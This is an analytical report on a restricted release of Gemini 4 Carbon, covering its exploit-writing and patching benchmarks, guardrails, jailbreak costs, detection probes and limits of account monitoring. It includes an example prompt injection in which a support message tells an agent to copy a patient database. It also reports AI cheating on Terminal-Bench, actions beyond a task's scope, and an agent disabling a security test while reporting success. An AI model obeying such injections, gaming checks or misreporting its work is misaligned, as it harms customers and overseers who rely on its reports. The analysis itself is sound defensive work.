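*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 344 real flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these, 137 were in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 103 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). All three are hard targets, with millions of lines of code each. Google's bounty program had paid more than $1.5 million for reports of the V8 flaws.

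For each flaw, the model has to write a proof of concept, an input that makes the program fail in the way the original report described. For V8, the input is JavaScript that puts the engine into a specific incorrect internal state. The testers run the input on three versions of the program: the vulnerable one, the one with the original patch and the latest one. A language model then judges whether any crash came from the intended flaw.

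An older, simpler rule accepts any input that crashes the vulnerable version and leaves the patched one running. Lee and colleagues found that this rule accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. For example, it can reject a right answer when a strong model reaches the same flaw by a route that the original patch didn't block. When they checked their own judge against the correct verdicts, 99.1% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 97.2% of the right answers.

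The judge deals with lucky crashes, but memorization is harder to address. The bugs come from public reports with published fixes, so a model's training data may include some of them. The researchers can keep adding newly disclosed bugs, which helps if testers score a model on bugs newer than its training data.

If Google ran all 344 tasks, Carbon solved about 303 and GPT-5.5 solved roughly 200. Carbon's result is a big improvement on a difficult test, and more impressive than the similar 86.2% that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored on CyberGym in September, because CyberGym's task descriptions can name the faulty function.

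SEC-bench Pro doesn't fully test a model's ability to find flaws, because each task concerns a bug that is known to exist and comes with specific instructions about triggering it. A tester at the booking company may spend a week on a part of the program that has nothing wrong with it, or investigate 30 suspicions of which two are real. The benchmark doesn't measure how well a model copes with that uncertainty.

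Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over beyond the test. While building and running it, Lee and colleagues found three real vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, one of which had already been reported. Another, a V8 sandbox escape, earned a $20,000 bounty from Google.

### ExploitGym: turning a flaw into an attack

A crash falls far short of an attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap using 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Some of its authors work at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the academic authors designed the benchmark. The companies commented on it, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

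A task goes like this:

1. The model gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it doesn't get the patch.
2. It has to run code on the target with privileges it should not have.
3. To prove that it did, it must submit a flag, a secret value stored where only such code can read it. The system generates the flag afresh, so a model can't remember it from training.
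4. A second AI system reads the record of the attempt. It rejects the attempt if the model used a different, easier flaw or reproduced a known public exploit.

The last step is the main protection against memorized answers. It is sensible, but a model that recalled an exploit and presented it as new reasoning might get past the judge.

With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April, solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17.5%. GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12. Carbon's 54.8% would be about 492 tasks, roughly three times as many as Mythos Preview solved.

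That comparison assumes Google kept to the paper's conditions, including the two-hour limit, and the software tools around the model made little difference. Differences in conditions or tools may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. I think this is the most important number Google published about Carbon.

Wang and colleagues got their main results with standard defenses switched off. One such defense puts parts of a program in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where they are. Another, in V8, limits what an attacker can reach after corrupting the engine's memory. Switching the defenses on cut the success rates substantially but not to zero. If Google used the main setting, Carbon's 54.8% comes from attacks on programs that were less protected than those on most people's computers.

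### CWE-bench: patching flaws

Running an exploit shows whether it works. A patch is harder to grade, because it can stop one attack but not its variants, or stop every attack by breaking the feature. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks on SEC-bench, an older patching test that is separate from SEC-bench Pro. *PatchBench* (2026) doubts that this score reflects the model's real ability. The flaws were public, so Sol may have memorized the developers' patches, and the test tried only one attack on each patch.

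Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tried to close both gaps with *CWE-bench*, a benchmark from Collinear, the evaluator that tested Flash Cyber. For its 250 tasks, the researchers inserted new flaws of 185 types into real open-source programs in eight languages. Because the flaws are new, there is no published fix that a model could have memorized. The researchers keep 150 of the tasks private and reject the published patch for the program's original bug.

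The model is told what the program does and what kinds of attack to worry about, but not what is wrong, where, or in how many places. In the booking program, the check might be missing from both the page that shows an appointment and the page that cancels one. A model that repaired only the first page would fail. To pass, the model must block the researchers' exploits within one hour, without internet access, while keeping the program's ordinary functions working. An automatic check, not an AI judge, decides the result.

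| Model | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (reported by Google) | 71.0% | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by 3.9 points, or about ten tasks out of 250, and Argon by 6 points. Its true lead over each could be smaller. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as failed when a model's safety filter blocks it, and Google ran Carbon without guardrails. If the other models had theirs on, their refusals account for part of Carbon's lead. If Google used only the 100 public tasks, on which Argon scored 67.8%, Carbon's lead over Argon would be only 3.2 points.

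The paper is dated 10 November, the day of Carbon's general release, and Carbon is not among the eleven models it covers. Carbon's 71.0% cannot safely be compared with the 47.2% that Flash Cyber scored in September, because Collinear may have changed the test in between. A leading model scored about the same as Flash Cyber in September, but the leading models now score in the high sixties.

Four attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, shown in the bottom row of the table, cost about 16 cents and produced at least one correct patch for 73.6% of the tasks, slightly more than Carbon managed in a single attempt. But somebody has to recognize the correct patch among the four. The benchmark checks this automatically, whereas a real developer has to rely on whatever tests her company has written. Still, a defender with good tests and no access to Carbon was not in a bad position.

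Combining models also helps. Given four attempts each, Opus 5.5, Argon and another frontier model, Muse Wonder, together solved 226 of the 250 tasks. Constantin reports that Carbon scored 61.2% on FrontierSWE 2, a test of general software engineering, behind GPT-6 Astra's 65.5%.

### What testing without guardrails means

Google ran all three tests with Carbon's guardrails off. Wang and colleagues also turned guardrails off for ExploitGym's main results, to measure the most a model could do. This is the right way to measure danger because guardrails can fail.

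The scores best reflect what a vetted defender could do with an unrestricted version, and also what a thief could do with a stolen copy. An ordinary customer who asked public Carbon for an exploit should run into refusals, so the public version would score below 54.8% on ExploitGym, perhaps much lower. Its patching score could fall too, because a filter might flag a request to search a program for security holes.

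An attacker with a jailbreak would fall somewhere in between. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's successful attacks took an average of 55 minutes and 226 calls to the model. A jailbreak would therefore have to keep working across many calls, while monitoring systems had most of an hour to detect it. But an attacker who already has most of an exploit may need the model for only one difficult step.

### Google's internal results

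Google also reported three results from its own teams:

- Carbon succeeded at writing secure code more than twice as often as Argon.
- The Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality patches than another lab's large frontier model.
- Wiz reported that Carbon led its tests of web penetration testing.

The secure-code result could matter a lot in the long run, because code written with fewer flaws needs less patching. But "more than twice" could mean a rise from 5% to 11%, which would still leave most of the code unsafe, or from 40% to 85%. Argon's rate must have been under 50%, but readers can infer little else without the number of tasks and a definition of secure.

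The Chrome figure is stranger. If the team was comparing success rates, a tenfold advantage means the unnamed rival must have succeeded on fewer than 10% of the Chrome tasks, while the leading rivals succeeded on roughly two thirds of those in CWE-bench. Chrome's bugs may be far harder than CWE-bench's, the team's standard for a high-quality patch may be much stricter, or the rival may have refused most of the work, as Anthropic's newer models had in a different Chrome test in July. These explanations have quite different implications for a defender choosing a model, and Google could settle the question by naming the rival and publishing the counts.

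For web penetration testing, the launch coverage gives only Carbon's rank. More detail would help the booking company, whose flaw is in a web program, because two of the three outside tests cover browser engines, the Linux kernel and programs written mostly in C and C++.

Outside benchmarks are better evidence, mainly because other people can repeat them, but they also have problems. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets. Only two document their time limits, and none monitors whether an agent calls additional models, so two companies can report scores on the same test after running it under different conditions. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which came out of a workshop on security agents, argues that researchers should treat benchmarks with the same suspicion as any security product, because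 "the benchmarks themselves are not yet secure".

### Google's own threshold for cyber risk

To judge how much ability is too much, which a benchmark score doesn't show, Google sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of harm in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google's November 2025 risk report on Gemini 3 Pro defines these as levels at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if nobody takes measures to prevent it.

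To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The level is a judgment about what someone could do with the model, and no published rule determines whether a model that scores 54.8% on ExploitGym, for example, has reached it. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists cyber as a misuse risk, along with manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It provides for security measures and limits on deployment in response.

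It is unclear whether Carbon reached the cyber level. Franzen (2026) notes in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google released no technical report with the announcement, and news coverage of the launch doesn't mention the level. The announcement gave the three benchmark scores and described Google's safeguards. Google's safety report for Argon, by contrast, has a cybersecurity chapter that assesses the model against the level and includes a section on independent outside testing.

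The restricted release doesn't show whether Carbon reached Google's own danger level, came close to it or stayed well below it. A company might well hold back a model that had reached such a level, but Google had also restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, and the only reason it gave then was that the technology is dual-use.

The US government's classified threshold for a covered frontier model is separate, and a model could pass one and not the other.

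Artificial Analysis's outside test covered only general ability. Google itself reported the cyber scores, using benchmarks that others designed. I see no particular reason to doubt the scores, but it would have helped if Google had published an evaluator's report on Carbon's attack abilities before the general release.

### What the scores imply for the restricted release

ExploitGym gives the strongest support for caution. A model that can write exploits for about half of a large set of known flaws removes much of the protection PHP had for years, at least where standard defenses are off. Such a model also shortens the time between a patch and the first attacks, because a published patch gives an attacker much the same information that ExploitGym gives the model.

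The SEC-bench Pro score also supports the restriction, but less strongly, because rivals' public models had been improving too. The patching score hardly supports it, because Carbon was only a few points better than models anyone could buy. Most defenders without access to Carbon therefore lost little during the 13 days, and the selected defenders gained the least in patching, the skill a head start most depends on. If they had Carbon without its guardrails, they did gain a much better way to prove that a flaw was dangerous, the kind of proof that restarted PHP's stalled repair.

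Most differences between real systems and the benchmarks make real attacks harder. In ExploitGym, the model has the source code and a working trigger, and it can reset the target to a clean state whenever an attempt goes wrong. An attacker can't reset a hospital's server at will, and if it crashes repeatedly, someone may investigate. An attacker who succeeds in exploiting the server still has to get through the rest of the network to reach anything valuable. None of the three tests measures whether a model can do this without being noticed.

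Some differences favor the attacker. A criminal group can work on a target for two weeks instead of two hours, and it can assign people to the steps the model can't complete. It also doesn't need a high success rate. If Carbon could exploit only one flaw in 20 with all the defenses on, an attacker with a list of 100 unpatched flaws would still expect about five working attacks.

The CWE-bench patching test leaves out nearly everything that happens after a model writes a patch. The task ends within an hour, when the automatic check passes, whereas PHP's users waited 71 days for a patch they could install.

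## 28 October to 10 November 2026: safeguards, general release and the value of 13 days

Google turned off Carbon's safeguards for the outside security tests, but they were on in the model it sold from 10 November. Google restricted the release partly to adjust those safeguards.

### What the guardrails catch and miss

**Training to refuse** is the first layer. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on similar but harmless requests paired with useful answers. The model should then refuse someone who asks outright how to steal patient records. It is less reliable when the harm depends on who is asking, which it can't check. Developers also can't anticipate every way of phrasing a request, and jailbreaks use phrasings they missed.

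**Real-time screening** adds a detector that doesn't rely on the model's own judgment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, studies one kind called a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers Gemini computes internally as it processes a request. Because Gemini already computes these numbers, a probe needs far less computation than a second language model reading every conversation.

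The researchers tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Earlier designs that worked on short messages did badly on long ones, a serious weakness when customers paste in whole programs. New designs handled long messages better but still needed varied training examples. The setup with the best accuracy for its cost used a probe to screen everything and a language model to check the doubtful cases. The paper covers only what users send, so catching a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking request would require another check.

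Even a good detector raises many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests come from people planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Raising the threshold for flagging a request would prevent most of the false alarms but let more attackers through. Feedback from Carbon's first users could help Google set that threshold, because it shows what real security work looks like. Google would learn less about attackers from it, since it had picked those users to keep attackers out.

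Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that broad filters are badly suited to cyber requests. In biology, a company can block many requests and annoy relatively few customers. When Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, the system misclassified the question as risky biology and switched him to a weaker model. But writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder inside a computer, is much like writing an ordinary driver, and a filter that blocked both would drive away the programmers who bring in much of the revenue.

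**Monitoring accounts** can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from a single request. One request to demonstrate a missing access check looks like a tester's work. Forty such requests in a week, each about a different company's program, look more suspicious, although a security consultancy might send the same thing. Monitoring works best against people who keep using the same account. It usually takes effect after the model has given some help, and it can miss someone who needs only a few answers.

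Gleave thinks account bans are weak for now because resellers make it cheap to get another account. He would require a minimum deposit, which raises the cost of replacing a banned account without making anyone prove their identity. Google's restriction of Carbon to paying customers has a little of this effect, but a customer who pays by the token may lose very little when Google closes the account.

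In July, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken at low cost, while those of two rival models held. Google may well have fixed the problem by the time it released Carbon, but the result is still a good reason to want outside test figures for Carbon.

Google's safety report on Argon has separate sections on how much cyber misuse its safeguards cover and how well they resist deliberate attacks. Carbon needed the same assessments, particularly given its ExploitGym score. In early November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of documents on how the company designed and tested each model, included Argon but not Carbon. Google had updated Argon's card on the day of its general release, so it may have planned to do the same for Carbon.

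### What the safety results measured

Google did publish some safety results with the October announcement. The table below draws on the accounts by Pogorelec and Constantin.

| What Google reported | Where the figure comes from | Carbon's result | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injections | Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark | None, against 0.7% for Argon | An outsider who hijacks a customer's model |
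| High-severity misalignment alerts | Google's internal coding environments | Almost 80% fewer | The model's own conduct |
| Successful cheating | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0%, with attempts at 0.4% | The model's own conduct |
| Actions beyond the task's scope | Google's own figures | 26% fewer | The model's own conduct |
| Unsupported claims | Google's internal tests | About half as many as Argon | The model's own conduct |

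None of these figures shows how often Carbon would help a criminal who asked for help. The prompt injection test comes closest because it involves attackers, but their victim is the customer. For example, the booking company might let Carbon read messages to its support desk, and an attacker could send one with hidden instructions to copy the appointment database to another server. An attacker who is the customer can simply ask Carbon for help, and the test doesn't measure whether it would comply.

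The improvement over Argon matters for agents that run for days, which might read thousands of files and web pages. At a success rate of 0.7%, about seven in every 1,000 such attacks would work. Carbon stopped every attack in the test, but its true rate may be above zero. If the test had included 1,000 attacks, a model with a true rate of 0.3% would have had about a one in 20 chance of stopping them all. Attackers can also keep inventing new wordings after a test ends.

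The misalignment alerts, which flag the model acting in ways its developers did not intend, come from ordinary use by Google's teams. An 80% fall is encouraging because real projects are messier than benchmarks, but the launch coverage does not include the starting number. A fall from 500 alerts to 100 would leave a very different problem from a fall from five to one. Fewer alerts could also mean that the monitors missed more. Google's engineers were presumably trying to get their work done, so the result is weak evidence of how Carbon would respond to people who set out to misuse it.

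On Terminal-Bench, AI agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. An agent cheats if it gets the test to record a success without doing the work properly. Carbon still tried to cheat occasionally, but none of its attempts succeeded. This matters to defenders because an agent asked to repair the booking program could instead disable the security test, report success and leave the patients' records exposed.

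A more reliable model is safer to work with, but most of these improvements would also help a thief who had got past the guardrails. Like the tester, he wants a model that stays on task and doesn't invent results.

Franzen reports that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on an independent test of factual knowledge, meaning it more often gave a wrong answer with confidence. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's finding about unsupported claims, because recalling facts is a different task from describing one's own work accurately. A defender should still check what Carbon says about unfamiliar software.

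### The general release of 10 November

Paying customers got Carbon in several products. Keverenge reports that developers could use it through the paid Gemini interface in Google AI Studio and Android Studio, and businesses could select it in Gemini for Business. Google AI Ultra subscribers got it in the Gemini app, in AI Mode in Google Search and in Antigravity, Google's coding platform. AI Mode required a personal account, was open only to adults in supported countries and had daily limits. Google did not say when subscribers on cheaper plans would get Carbon.

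The introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Google had not said in October when this price would end, but both rates were now due to double on 1 December. Defenders outside Fairwind therefore had three weeks to scan their code at half price, which was longer than the restricted release had lasted.

Google also previewed /swarm, an Antigravity feature that divides one request among several AI agents. Carbon can plan the work while faster models carry out the parts. Together they could search a large program for flaws more cheaply than Carbon alone, and defenders no longer needed Google's approval to try this.

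As for what had changed since October, Newzroom dot Africa's *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (2026) describes new security results in Google's announcement:

- Project Fortify, Google's internal system for finding, sorting and fixing flaws, found every flaw in an internal benchmark when it used Carbon. When it sorted real flaws from false alarms, its precision was 95%, so about one in 20 of those it marked as real was not.
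- Google's cloud vulnerability researchers used Carbon to prove that attackers could exploit two bugs, which helped to get both reclassified as critical.
- Wiz's Scan for Good program used Carbon to find zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, in under two hours.

The two reclassified bugs are the most interesting result because, as with PHP, an exploit showed that a known bug deserved more attention. Google said it would share the details once the disclosure process was complete, so that process was still running when Google opened Carbon to everyone who could pay. Some users of the affected software may not have had a fix yet.

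All three results came from Google's own teams, and none covers repairs. An outside partner might have had good reasons for staying quiet, especially if it was still fixing a flaw.

The announcement seems to have given less detail about the guardrails, although Google had cited them as a reason for the wait. Newzroom dot Africa concluded that the guardrails for dual-use cyber tasks "remain unclear", and was still waiting for Google's reply when it published. A security team deciding whether to buy Carbon would want to know whether it could ask for a proof of concept, and whether repeated requests might get its account suspended.

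The public can't easily judge how well the guardrails worked after the release. A criminal who gets past them has no reason to say so, and a programmer who is wrongly refused will often reword the request or switch models. Google could help by publishing how many cyber requests it blocked, how many accounts it suspended and how often it reversed a suspension on appeal. The last figure would give a rough idea of how often the filters stopped legitimate work.

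### What stayed reserved for Fairwind partners

After 10 November, Fairwind partners no longer had exclusive access to Carbon. But Google DeepMind still reserves its "Gemini for cyber" models for a set of partners, who can also use them in CodeMender. At the general release, these models included Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Eight days later, Google announced that a security variant of Neon would go to partners first.

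Partners also keep permission to do work that a public filter may block. This could matter more than the choice of model to the booking company's tester, who needs to prove that a flaw is real. It is unclear whether partners kept a version of Carbon with looser guardrails, which would be the most valuable thing Google could offer them.

Partners therefore kept an advantage after the 13 days ended, because the version of Carbon released to the public on 10 November had guardrails. To get anything like the help a partner could request directly, a criminal would need a jailbreak or enough skill to break the work into harmless-looking steps. This is the best answer to the complaint that 13 days is far too short, but it depends on how well the guardrails work.

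### A worked example: 400 clinics

The patch for PHP2Shell came 63 days after Wiz discovered the flaw, almost five times the length of Carbon's restricted release. Attackers can exploit a known flaw much faster than that. Claude Mythos Preview's successful attacks in ExploitGym took 55 minutes on average. Organizations take longer to install patches. In the days after PHP's announcement, Wiz saw the number of organizations with at least one vulnerable server fall by 47.9%, so more than half of the affected organizations still had one.

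Suppose Google had chosen the booking company as one of its first defenders and given it Carbon on 28 October, the earliest possible day. The number of flaws and the size of the team below are invented, but the success rates come from the figures above and Carbon's patching score.

1. On Thursday 29 October Carbon scans the booking program and reports 40 flaws. At Project Fortify's precision, 38 are real.
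2. Carbon writes patches for all 38. At its CWE-bench rate of 71%, 27 of them work. The company's tests reject the other 11, which the developers will have to fix by hand later.
3. Two developers can review four patches a day between them. The 27 good ones take seven working days, from Friday 30 October to Monday 9 November.
4. The company ships the update on Tuesday 10 November, the day Google opens Carbon to paying customers.
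5. If the clinics act like the organizations that Wiz observed, about 192 of the 400 install the update within days and 208 do not.

On this schedule, the company uses its head start well but protects no clinics before the head start ends. Carbon's part of the work takes about a day, while the review takes seven. Doubling the number of reviewers would cut the review to four days, so the company might gain more from two extra developers than from a better model.

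The developers could also review the patches for the five most dangerous flaws first. They would then finish those on Monday 2 November and ship them the next day. By the general release, about 192 clinics could have those five fixes, probably including the one for the missing check on patients' appointments.

The early update puts the other 208 clinics at risk, because from 3 November an attacker can use it to find the flaws. The attacker can't use Carbon yet but can buy access to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and may not need a model at all for a flaw as simple as this one, so keeping Carbon restricted for another month would not have protected those clinics.

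If the company instead runs the program on its own servers and the clinics use it through a browser, a single update on 3 November protects all 400 clinics a week before the general release. How a company delivers its software can therefore matter more than the length of the head start.

The example is probably optimistic about the model's success rates, and perhaps about how quickly clinics would install the update. Both success rates come from benchmarks, and real code may be harder. PHP2Shell drew urgent warnings from government agencies, but an email about an update to a booking program might sit in someone's inbox for a month.

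### Who can use two weeks

A short head start most helps organizations that can change their software quickly and everywhere. Browser makers and large cloud services can do this because their products mostly update automatically or run on machines the companies control. An organization that finds a flaw it can't fix can also use the two weeks to disconnect the affected system, limit who can reach it or watch it more closely until a patch arrives.

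Google's work on the guardrails could also have lasting value, since any improved filters would apply to every later customer. Two weeks of requests from a few defenders is a small and unusual sample, though. It would include plenty of exploit development and malware analysis but perhaps little of the ordinary programming that filters interrupt by mistake. Google's own engineers could supply some examples of that programming.

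The larger problem is that 13 days is very little time to work through the backlog. The August open letter on AI-powered defense concerned weaknesses that had built up over years. Otto reports that security experts expect two to three years of upheaval as AI finds flaws faster than defenders can respond. Even if the upheaval lasts only two years, Carbon's restricted release was less than 2% as long.

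Carbon's main security skills don't address many of the weaknesses the letter describes, such as weak authentication, employees with more access than they need, badly configured systems and unpatched software. An organization with those problems already knows roughly what to do. The letter asks for tools, funding and hands-on support for critical infrastructure operators with small budgets, and a hospital with two IT staff probably needs the hands-on support first.

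### GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, the nearest comparison, while Carbon was still restricted. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model would go first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red. That program gives security teams advanced or nonpublic models for red teaming (authorized mock attacks).

GPT-6 Cyber is more like Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber than like Carbon, because OpenAI built it for security work and already sold its general model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Daybreak Red customers therefore get a more capable cyber model as well as looser limits.

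OpenAI gave more concrete examples than Google of what its model could do. It said GPT-6 had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. It said the model had also found and confirmed a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that would let an attacker run code remotely. Johnson reports that OpenAI had told the software's owners about all of the vulnerabilities and that the owners had patched them.

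If so, OpenAI did much of the defensive work before it gave the model to customers, and the public learned of the flaws after patches existed. For software that everyone shares, this may be a better use of early access than a two-week release to selected partners. The company can keep searching for as long as the repairs take, and it doesn't need to trust many outsiders. It still needs maintainers who can handle the reports, and users who install the patches. Google seems to have done some of this with Carbon, but it has published fewer details.

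The two companies also worried about different failures. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face hack to teach it which systems it may touch, so that it would not go too far when working for a legitimate customer. OpenAI also added stricter identity and account security, mainly to guard against malicious customers, along with more check-ins when a customer requests risky work and monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

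A company can lose its customers' trust by monitoring them closely. In late October, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, its program for finding and patching flaws, that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Members objected that OpenAI might train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, later said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Google avoids much of this dispute with CodeMender by promising that its engineers can't read customers' sessions.

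### Rival models and the real deadline

OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Cyber, so it did not shorten the head start that Carbon gave defenders. If anything, it gave them another strong tool. Models already on general sale did weaken the head start. They came within a few points of Carbon at patching, though they probably trailed by more at writing exploits. An attacker with some skill and access to one of these models had no particular reason to wait for 10 November.

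Open-weight models create a different deadline. No company screens requests to them or closes accounts, and users can train away the refusals. Once an open-weight model can write exploits as well as Carbon, Google's guardrails will no longer keep that ability from anyone with the hardware to run it. Defenders have until then to prepare for the most dangerous uses, or until someone finds a reliable jailbreak for a model like Carbon, if that happens first. That could be many months after the general release, but nobody can tell the booking company when.
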